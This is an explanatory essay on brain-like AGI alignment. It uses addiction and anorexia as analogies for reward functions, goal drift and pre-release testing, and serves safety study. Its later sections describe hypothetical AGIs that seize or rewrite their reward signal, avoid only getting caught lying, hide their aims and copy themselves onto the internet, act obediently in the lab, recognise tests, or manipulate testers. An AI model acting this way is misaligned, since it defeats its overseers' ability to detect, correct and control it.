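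Many other changes make little difference. Most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it, and most girls who diet never develop anorexia. So the second step is true only if "can" does not mean "usually will". Designers would also need to know which changes matter, and they may not be able to tell from the reward. The psychiatrist Ainslie (2024) argues that addictions are rewarded in the same way as useful choices and differ only in their course over time.

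Human drives usually don't produce anorexia, but this is less reassuring for AGIs. If a company trained one AGI and ran a million copies of it, all of them would start with the same values, so a single bad outcome in training would affect every copy.

### Human drives in a mind that is not human

Byrnes describes two ways designers might try to give a brain-like AGI good values. They could decide what it should want and try to make it want that, or they could work out which innate drives underlie human kindness and conscience and install those drives. One clear attraction of the second plan is that such drives have already produced many decent adults. If the AGI resembled a human in every respect, designers could predict its behaviour by looking at people.

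Byrnes thinks even an AGI with human-like social drives would fall outside the range of human minds. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists might understand only a fifth of the relevant circuitry, even if that fifth accounted for most of the effect. Designers might also want to improve on human drives, for instance by removing the pleasure people take in a rival's misfortune and raising compassion above any human level. Byrnes believes the drives behind these two feelings are separate, but he expects changing them to have side effects. The AGI could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human brain, and he doesn't know how that would affect its motives. To predict its values, designers would need a detailed theory, which nobody has, of how social drives and experience combine to form a conscience.

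A loving upbringing would not be enough to give a brain-like AGI good values. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees at home from birth, and some have been terribly injured, because these animals lack the drives that make a human child respond as its parents hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same point about rebellious teenagers. A machine would come to hate its makers after harsh treatment, or become kind after gentle treatment, only if its design included that response.

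A brain-like AGI's childhood would also end, and it would keep learning in the outside world, where its trainers could no longer control what it found rewarding. Byrnes compares it to people who move to a distant city as adults and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better than the ones their parents taught them. He treats this as only a starting point, because people from different cultures differ in their ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect in childhood can do lasting harm. An AGI might also do something irreversible before later experience had corrected its early lessons. Twin studies usually find that a shared home has little effect, but they compare fairly ordinary homes, and an AGI's childhood could be unlike any of them.

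Competition could make that childhood even stranger. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times as fast as a person and live through 20 years in about a week. If its upbringing required 2,000 hours of conversation with people, it would take about three months, even if they talked around the clock. A company in a hurry might instead train it on sped-up videos of people, which Byrnes thinks is worth considering.

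The third step is therefore hard to deny, but an AGI could also differ from people in ways that make it safer. Designers could leave out hunger, jealousy and the desire for power, which are some common causes of human cruelty.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Byrnes uses "outer misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the designers' intention and the reward function. This happens if designers want an honest AGI but reward it whenever its supervisor believes what it says. "Inner misalignment" is a mismatch between the reward function and the learned value function, as when designers penalise every lie but the AGI learns only to avoid getting caught.

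In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes illustrates inner misalignment with people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate drives would reward the drug, but their learned values stop them from taking it. Some people with an opioid addiction also take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids so that they are no longer rewarding. This makes sense for the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that ignored its rewards and then changed them.

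Natural selection had no intentions, so to place addiction and anorexia in this scheme, we need a substitute for the designer's intention. The table below uses the person's health.

| Case | What the drives would reward | What the person has learned to value | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows about heroin refuses to try it | Heroin, strongly | Staying away from heroin | Inner |
| Someone tries heroin and then seeks it | Heroin, strongly | Heroin, strongly | Outer |
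| In Redish's model, a drug worth 10 comes to seem worth 16.5 | The drug, moderately | The drug, far more than it is worth | Both |
| A girl diets because people praise her | Praise | Dieting, as a way to get praise | Outer |
| She dreads a food that would be only mildly unpleasant | Avoiding it, slightly | Avoiding it at almost any cost | Inner |

Neither disorder belongs entirely to one kind, and how we classify addiction depends on what we count as reward. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes people who want a drug even though they see nothing good in it. Their wanting no longer matches the reward if reward means pleasure, which makes the problem inner, but it may match closely if reward means the dopamine signal. The classification of anorexia would also change if Guisinger were right that it is an inherited response to famine, because then the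 drives themselves would push people to refuse food.

Perfect inner alignment would not be safe either. An AGI that predicted its rewards perfectly would expect more reward from taking control of its own reward signal than from any other plan. If it didn't, it would be inner-misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge each change in the value function by whether it brings the AGI closer to what they intended, even if the change makes the function worse at predicting reward.

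### Too much correction or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes asks how long rewards should keep changing an AGI's desires, a process he calls sculpting. The longer it continues, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for helping people and has learned to value helping at 10, but it can get 12 by threatening them until they give it a good rating. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value it places on threats would rise from 0 to 6 after the first threat, 9 after the second and 10.5 after the third, when it would start to prefer threats to helping. If its designers stopped the learning after the second threat, it would still prefer to help.

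Stopping the learning causes other problems. The agent keeps whatever it happened to want at that point, which may depend on the order of its early experiences. Byrnes is more concerned about what happens when the agent's ideas change. An agent with a fixed desire for "human flourishing" will still learn about the world, and will eventually encounter a situation that fits one part of that idea and conflicts with another. A person in this position can keep checking how each option feels, and their social drives will keep influencing those feelings. An AGI without those drives could resolve the conflict in a way that people would find appalling.

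The human disorders include failures of both kinds. As a person keeps taking a drug, their desires fit a misleading reward more and more closely. A person who dreads a food and never eats it gives the fear no chance to change. In Byrnes's similar account of a fear of spiders, the brain predicts fear, the prediction itself sets off the fear, and so the person never learns that a garden spider is harmless.

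An agent can also limit how much reward shapes its values. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this kind of choice deliberate incomplete exploration. An AGI could protect good values in the same way, but it could also protect bad ones by avoiding experiences that would correct them. An AGI might also be able to change its own learning rate, which people cannot do.

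Byrnes suspects that the brain solves part of this problem by pausing some learning when people are alone. When another person is present, they would learn what compassion applies to, and when nobody is there, that learning would stop. This could explain why most people don't gradually stop caring about absent friends, even when they could gain by cheating them. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build an AGI that strikes the right balance.

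### Goals that drift

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trade-off. People readily change what they want. They learn to like mushrooms, switch political parties, and sometimes go from hating drugs to using them and back again. Herd and colleagues call this motivation drift and attribute it to the kind of learning that makes money matter to people.

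Writing fixed goals into the AGI's code might not prevent such drift, because the AGI would still learn and could interpret the same goal differently as its understanding of the world changed. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. An AGI with the goal of making people happy might at first treat them kindly, but later conclude that forcing heroin on them would make them happier.

People have some protection against representation drift because their values can outlast the beliefs that first supported them. Someone who loses their Christian faith may still think it right to help the poor, since helping has become rewarding in itself. Designers who prevented motivation drift by fixing an AGI's goals would remove this protection and make representation drift more dangerous.

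An agent might also deliberately rewrite its motivation system to make its goals easier to satisfy, or feed itself false evidence that it had met them. For example, an agent that values rabbits might simulate some instead of caring for real ones. An agent that judged every plan by its present goals should refuse to rewrite them, because doing so would keep it from achieving them. But working out the full consequences of every plan takes a lot of computation, so an AGI might often rely on quick estimates based on past rewards. These estimates could make a new source of easy pleasure look attractive, as it does to people, simply because new pleasures have been good before.

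Herd and colleagues concluded in 2018 that imitating the human motivation system would probably be easier and safer than writing out goals by hand. They thought most people would use great power to improve other people's lives. In 2017 the same four researchers had argued for using humans as a guide to the safety of brain-like AGI. They proposed giving it human social drives, then raising it in a human family.

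Herd no longer thinks this approach is adequate. He doubts that designers will copy the social drives successfully, and he thinks people's good behaviour depends partly on a society that an AGI would not share. He also points out that people with normal social drives have taken part in slavery and genocide, some because they feared opposing their peers and others because they had persuaded themselves the victims were not really human. If he is right, the behaviour of healthy people is as much a warning about brain-like AGI as addiction is.

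### Why most people do not seek heroin

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a more hopeful reading of the same facts. It argues that reward shapes what an agent wants without usually becoming what it wants. Some learning methods come with a proof that the agent will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world is worth 1,000, the journey takes 30 steps, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10 percent. From home the drug is worth about 42, more than a nearby meal worth 10, so an agent covered by the proof would set off to get it. But the proof assumes that the agent explores every option, which would soon kill it. People don't explore this way, and most who know about heroin never go looking for it.

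Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, which were about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will have no strong reason to press it, because it has never acted for the sake of the button. It may even see that pressing the button would make it care less about rubbish, and decide not to.

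In a discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, one participant argues that their own reward circuitry would rate heroin highly, but they refuse it because of what they have learned over a lifetime. Anyone who studied only that circuitry would get their values wrong. Turner's view therefore implies that wireheading is less likely, but it also supports the fourth step, because designers could not read an AGI's values from its reward function.

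Byrnes also thinks agents mostly want the things that led to reward, but he doesn't find this reassuring. An agent that earns a reward whenever someone presses a red button may come to want the button pressed. It could then seize the button without wanting to tamper with the wire behind it.

In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay concerns a particular family of learning methods, which includes PPO, the algorithm in Metoyer's experiments. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that a broad range of algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. Metoyer's agents partly fit Turner's view, since none became devoted to the button. But the button still kept most of them from learning their task, so a badly designed reward can do harm even if the agent never aims at it.

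The heroin example also offers limited reassurance, since people refuse heroin largely because they know what it has done to others. Fear of addiction was one reason Robins's soldiers gave for refusing it. An AGI would have no such warning about an experience that no earlier agent had had, just as the first people to try a new drug have none. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing it would do, as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. This precaution works only if designers already know which experiences are dangerous.

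### Evidence from language models

Byrnes thinks that the capable and usually helpful behavior of today's language models is weak evidence about a brain-like AGI, because of how the models learn. A model that learns to predict the next word in human text will also write that word, so it picks up human manners along with human knowledge. People, by contrast, copy each other only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a friend they admire has started, and lose interest if a person they despise starts too.

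An AGI that learned mainly from its own rewards would not inherit human manners in this way. It would have human social drives only if its designers supplied them, and Byrnes expects that without them it would cooperate only while cooperation served its own aims.

Pope thinks the models and the brain have much more in common. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he said that both learn mostly by predicting what they will sense next, and that a smaller amount of learning from reward directs the result. He thinks developers should form an AI's values through a process as close as possible to the human one, because people don't fully know what their values contain. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a painter who paints it again may also reproduce the texture and smell, which the photographer might not have known were important.

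One reader of Byrnes's essay on sculpting objected that Anthropic's Claude models already use moral intuitions to reason about fairly unfamiliar situations. The reader also thought that much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate drives. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. If people learned to object to it through culture, an AI that learned from human culture might learn to object too.

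The disagreement depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from imitation and how much from reward. In 2025 Byrnes thought that language models still owed most of their abilities to imitation, but he saw a small and growing amount of callous behaviour as developers trained them more on reward. More of this training weakens his reason for discounting the models as evidence. If a model that had learned mostly from reward were reliably kind, it would be real evidence against his view.

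### What designers can do that evolution could not

Human drives evolved without anyone trying to foresee addiction, so its appearance does not show that careful designers would miss a similar problem. AGI designers could retrain an agent with different rewards, as researchers already do with simpler agents. They could also save a copy before a risky experience and return to it if the agent changed for the worse. Parents can do neither with a child, and Byrnes adds in his reply to Miller that they also can't directly access a child's reward centres or read the child's thoughts well enough to reward the right ones. He thinks designers who could do both perfectly would probably get an AGI with the values they intended.

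Real designers will have imperfect tools. At present they train an agent, see what it does, and change the rewards or the training environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent can plan around its programmers. An agent with the wrong aim could treat correction as an obstacle, hide its aim, and copy itself somewhere they can't reach. People also hide addictions, but they can't copy themselves or rewrite their own brains.

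New abilities would also give an AGI options that no person has had. Its value function would have to judge an unfamiliar plan by comparing parts of it with past experience, so its estimates would be least reliable for the least familiar plans. After the AGI tried a bad plan, the reward function would usually lower its estimate of that plan, but this correction might never come if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

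These disorders also distress the people who have them. Many people with an addiction wish they didn't want the drug, and may seek treatment as a result. Byrnes thinks that people who reject their own desires in this way nearly always do so out of pride or shame about how others see them. He expects that an AGI that wants something will, by default, also want to keep wanting it, so an AGI with a harmful value might have no reason to ask for help.

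## Could testing reveal such motivations before an AGI is released?

If an AGI with a harmful value has no reason to ask for help, its designers will have to find that value themselves. The human and animal cases suggest what a test would need. Rats lose weight dangerously when they have both a running wheel and a short feeding time, but cope with either alone, so a test has to combine the right circumstances. It also has to run long enough for the motivation to appear, since some Parkinson's patients took a dopamine agonist for years before developing a compulsion. The agent needs a chance to act on the motivation, as a gambler needs somewhere to bet. Someone also has to watch for signs of it, which the staff of the early agonist trials did not do.

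### Why Byrnes wants a plan first

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that he would like designers to have a detailed plan for giving a brain-like AGI good motivations, a list of the plan's assumptions, and a way to test each one. He thinks they are very far from this because they still lack any plan that could plausibly work. He would look for such a plan before working out how to test it.

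Byrnes's favourite candidate is an AGI that enjoys working out the truth and takes pride in telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A very capable AGI might often be sure that nobody could catch it, so pride alone would have to keep it honest. Designers could test whether it would by giving copies of the AGI chances to lie when discovery seemed impossible.

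In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes explained why he wants the plan to come before the testing. Designers with a theory of why their AGI should turn out well can use a test to check it, while those without one can only train an AGI, watch how it behaves, adjust the training and try again. Byrnes strongly supports testing, but he distrusts this second approach because any test world will differ from the real one, and training that produces good values in the test could produce bad values in the real world. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AGI, replied that most progress in machine learning has come from tinkering, with theory coming later.

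Research on addiction gives each of them some support. Redish's theory was specific enough for a single experiment with rats to refute its simplest form. But a theory can also mislead testers, as the biology of dopamine would have before patients on dopamine agonists began to gamble. Some testing should therefore look for problems that the designers' theory doesn't predict.

No brain-like AGI exists, so every test for one is still a proposal, though researchers have tried versions of some tests on simpler systems.

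| Test | Human disorder that motivates it | Tried on existing systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Many random starts | Addiction | Yes, in small agents |
| One drive changed at a time | Compulsions caused by dopamine agonists | Yes, in small agents |
| Drives and environments changed together | Anorexia | A few combinations, in small agents |
| Long runs with continued learning | Addiction and anorexia | Not on the scale of years; language models have done long tasks without new learning |
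| Unusually strong rewards | Addiction | Yes, in small agents |
| Reading the value function | Anorexia | Only related work on language models |

### Many copies from different random starts

The nearly identical mice in Geneva responded differently to the same shocks, so one animal's good behavior is weak evidence of how another will behave. Artificial agents vary too. In nine of Metoyer's 80 DoorKey runs without a reset button, the agent failed to learn the task. Training many copies from different random starts could reveal a harmful motivation that only some of them acquire.

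The more copies designers run, the rarer the failures they can rule out. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that 300 independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*) to the power 300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So if 300 runs all succeed, designers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
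|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Anorexia affects about 1 percent of women. If a motivation were equally common among trained AGIs, a test of 300 of them would have about a 5 percent chance of missing it. If a company then trained one more AGI in the same way and released it, there would be up to a 1 percent chance that every copy had the motivation.

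The runs also have to be independent. Suppose designers use only ten environments, with 30 runs in each, and the environment alone determines whether an agent fails. They have then tested only ten independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 26 percent.

Even if an agent behaves well in every run, the results support conclusions only about environments like those tested. Metoyer's agents repeatedly dropped the key only when their needs grew quickly. If Metoyer had tested only slow growth, more runs would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the problem.

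### One drive at a time

Designers could look for side effects like the compulsions of patients on dopamine agonists by strengthening, weakening or removing one term of the reward function and training again. With 10 drives and 3 settings for each, including the original setting, they would need to test the original design and 20 variants. At 300 runs per design, that is 6,300 runs.

Changing the reward function can greatly change what a program learns to do. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, describes a program that learns a board game from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two signs, the same program becomes extremely good at losing. Even a small change can matter, as when a modest penalty for using Metoyer's reset button led to successful learning in every run.

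But a change in values may not show in behaviour. Byrnes thinks that brain-like AGIs with a thousand different reward functions could have a thousand very different sets of desires, yet might all act alike for a while because of instrumental convergence. Designers who compared the AGIs then could conclude that the drive they had changed made no difference.

Designers also draw some distinctions between drives that the reward function can't implement. For example, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects. Changing the size of the penalty won't show whether the AGI has learned to avoid lying or only to avoid getting caught. To find out, designers have to change the environment so that the AGI has some chances to lie undetected.

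### Drives and environments together

Activity-based anorexia is the clearest reason for tests to vary several conditions at once. Metoyer's experiments also show how varying one condition at a time could mislead, since artificial needs helped the agents learn DoorKey only when they had no reset button.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. With 10 drives and 10 features of the environment, each at 3 settings, there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Running each once, at one second per run, would take 110 years. Running each 300 times would require about a trillion runs. If each factor could also change once, halfway through a run, there would be 3^40 combinations, or about 12 billion billion.

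Designers can do much better than this if the harm depends on only a few factors. Each run tests one setting of each factor, and so one combination of settings for each of the 190 pairs of factors. Suppose designers make 300 runs and choose all 20 settings at random each time. Suppose also that only one combination causes harm, and that it does so in one run out of ten.

| Factors that must coincide | Possible settings of those factors | Chance that 300 runs include a failure |
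|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 96% |
| 3 | 27 | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 31% |
| 6 | 729 | 4% |

A random search of this size would almost certainly reveal a danger that needs two factors, like the wheel and the short feeding time. Anorexia in a person may need more: a diet, praise, an anxious temperament, a certain age and enough weight loss, perhaps in that order. The search would probably miss a danger like that. A sound theory would help. If it narrowed the possible causes to three factors, designers could test all 27 combinations 300 times each with 8,100 runs.

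Testers cannot vary a factor that nobody has thought of. Someone who studied caged rats before 1967 might have listed food, light, temperature and company as factors to test, and left out access to a running wheel.

### Long runs with continued learning

Addiction and anorexia both develop through repetition, so a short test may end before they appear. About 52 percent of the French Parkinson's patients who had taken an agonist developed a compulsion within five years. If new cases had appeared at a steady rate, about 14 percent would have developed one within a year, and fewer than 4 percent within three months.

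A long test run could reveal a motivation that builds up slowly, or one that appears only after the agent learns something new. It could also show that an early problem goes away, as when nearly all of Metoyer's KeyCorridor agents stopped their repeated pick-ups. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran the closest test on language models, but their models were not learning from reward during the task, so the test can't show how learned values change.

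Byrnes thinks tests before release can't give high confidence, mainly because an AGI would keep learning. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), he argues that an AGI could not run a company unless it kept working things out in fields its designers had never considered. The relevant comparison is how a person's values change over decades. Byrnes has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind, yet says he has almost no idea what humanity will be like in the future.

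This may be too pessimistic about ordinary learning. A person learns something from reading the morning paper, but someone who had studied them closely for a year could still predict most of what they would do afterward. Byrnes accepts this, but he expects companies to want general-purpose AGIs that can learn whatever a job requires. A standard test would then come before the AGIs spent years learning different things in thousands of jobs.

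Finding enough people to talk to the AGI might be a bigger obstacle to testing than computing time. If a brain-like AGI could live through 20 years in a week, as Byrnes estimates, a company with 300 suitable machines could give 300 copies a 20-year test in that week. But if each copy needed 2,000 hours of conversation with people, the test would take 600,000 hours of human time, or the full-time work of 300 people for a year.

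### Unusually strong rewards

Regulators check whether animals will work to get a new drug, and designers could test a copy of an AGI in a similar way. They could offer it a source of reward twice as strong as anything in its training, then ten times as strong, and record when it abandons its task. They could then take the reward away and measure how long the copy keeps looking for it. Behzadan's drug in the game of Snake and Metoyer's reset button were small versions of the first step, but neither experiment included the second.

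The reward offered in a test could also be a chance to cheat. Byrnes expects an AGI to discover that breaking rules unnoticed is rewarded, first in minor, easily excused cases, and to become bolder as this earns it more reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes a possible result, an AGI that acts obediently in the laboratory while it looks for an opportunity to copy itself onto the internet. To test for this, designers could deliberately leave gaps in the supervision, increase what the AGI could gain by exploiting them, and record its choices with a system it doesn't know about.

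An AGI might refuse a strong reward for the same reason that people refuse heroin. The refusal would be a good sign about its present values, but it wouldn't show what would happen if the AGI came across the reward by accident. To find that out, designers would need to expose some copies to the reward without giving them a choice.

This test can include only rewards the designers can imagine. Byrnes illustrates the problem with a fictional designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food and an interest in exploring, and tests them in the Africa of that time. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and fentanyl. Her test could have revealed the effect of fentanyl only if she had invented it first. Byrnes thinks technology tends to produce things that satisfy drives more and more directly.

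He also worries that artificial companions could be more rewarding than real friends, much as sweets can be more rewarding than nourishing food. An AGI with human-like social drives might have the same weakness. Its designers could at least test this by offering it a simulated friend more rewarding than any real person and seeing whether it still cared about people.

### Reading the value function

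A girl who never eats a food she dreads gives observers little evidence of how bad she expects it to be. Designers might be able to inspect an AGI's expectations directly. They could have it consider thousands of plans, such as asking its supervisors for help or taking control of the reward button, and read the value it assigned to each. This could reveal a dangerous motivation before the AGI had a chance to act on it.

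Designers would first have to know which plan the AGI was considering. In Byrnes's model, learned concepts are unlabeled patterns, and each AGI would form its own. Cannell suggests building AGIs that think in words and listening to their internal monologue. Byrnes supports trying this, but his own inner speech is full of invented terms, and he often uses the same word for very different thoughts. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) gives three further reasons to doubt that reading an AGI's mind would be enough by itself: the size of the system, the fact that it keeps learning, and pressure from competitors who skip the work.

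Work on existing models has made progress. Lee and colleagues, for example, changed how two language models bet by altering their internal activity. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) argues that current methods explain a good deal about what happens inside models but rarely lead to a correction. Barez proposes a system that would let people such as doctors and lawyers question a model about its behaviour and order specific changes without knowing how it works inside.

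### An agent that recognises the test

All of these tests except reading the value function depend on the agent behaving as it would after release. An agent that wanted to be released could behave well whenever it suspected a test. If such agents recognised 95 percent of tests, the upper limit on the share of agents with a harmful motivation after 300 runs without a failure would be about 20 percent instead of 1 percent.

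In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes testing agents by raising them in simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes. The agents would spend their whole lives there without discovering that their world was simulated, and would have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Magic would replace technology, so that designers could see how an agent behaved once it had enormous power. Nobody has done this with a brain-like AGI.

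Cannell also wants to control the agents' religion. If they believed that a god would reward kindness after death, they would have a selfish reason to be kind, and designers could not tell whether they cared about anyone. Inspecting their minds at every important decision might show this, but he thinks it could take too many resources. He would design worlds whose religions either had no divine judgement or based it on rules unrelated to kindness.

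Byrnes thinks this would help contain an AGI but would make the test less informative. The released AGI would know about computers, and learning about them could change how it understood itself and everything it cared about. Cannell replied that people born 2,000 years ago and people born recently differ little in how much they care about others, although their worlds are very different.

That may be true of kindness, but it is less reassuring for the motivations behind addiction and anorexia. A simulated world without heroin or television would not have revealed the risks that appeared in Vietnam and Fiji.

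### A world that no test contains

*Alignment as an evaluation problem* treats the question as a software testing problem. Testing alone would be enough if the test cases covered every use of the system, including actions that only a superhuman mind could think of, but nobody can write a list that complete.

Real people are especially hard to include in a simulated world. Leaving them out omits the beings whose treatment matters most, but an AGI that can talk to its testers may be able to manipulate them. Cannell would allow some careful human involvement early, perhaps to teach the first agents. Designers could then test whether an AGI's concern for its simulated neighbours extended to humans, but the AGI would still be meeting humans for the first time in that final step.

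The AGI would also change the world after its release. A reader of *Sharp left turn discourse* argued that if each new model is only about 10 percent more capable than the last, safety methods that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes replied that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with almost the same brains. An AGI that learned for itself could likewise become far more capable after its final test, without its makers building a new model.

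### What copies make possible

Designers would nevertheless have advantages that psychiatrists lack. They could save an AGI just before it encountered a strong reward, then give the reward to 300 copies and withhold it from another 300. All 600 would start with identical minds, so a large difference between the groups would almost certainly come from the reward. Designers could also examine the saved copy to see whether an unusual response predated the reward, which scans of people who are already ill can't show.

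Testers could also find out what caused a failure. If one run in 300 went wrong, they could restart it from successive saved points, change one experience at a time, and see when the harmful motivation stopped appearing. A failure that required six factors would be hard to find, but once found it could be fairly easy to analyze. This would help develop the theory that Byrnes says is missing, which testers could then use to choose the next combinations to test.

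Cannell expects the extra cost to be modest because developers already make many experimental training runs. If they made those runs in simulated worlds, they might need only one more, for the AGI they meant to release. Such experiments could raise an ethical problem if the copies can suffer. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, and storing any copies that might matter morally so they could be run again later.

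Checks can also continue after release. Byrnes considers this more promising than testing beforehand because real designers could watch their creations every day, whereas Ev left hers alone for 100,000 years. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes several largely independent safeguards, which it compares to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. They include inspecting a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model soon after release.

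If three safeguards each missed 20 percent of harmful motivations, and their misses were independent, only 0.8 percent would get past all three. But if 10 percent of harmful motivations were of a kind that none of the safeguards could detect, such as those that appear only after years of learning, at least 10 percent would get through.
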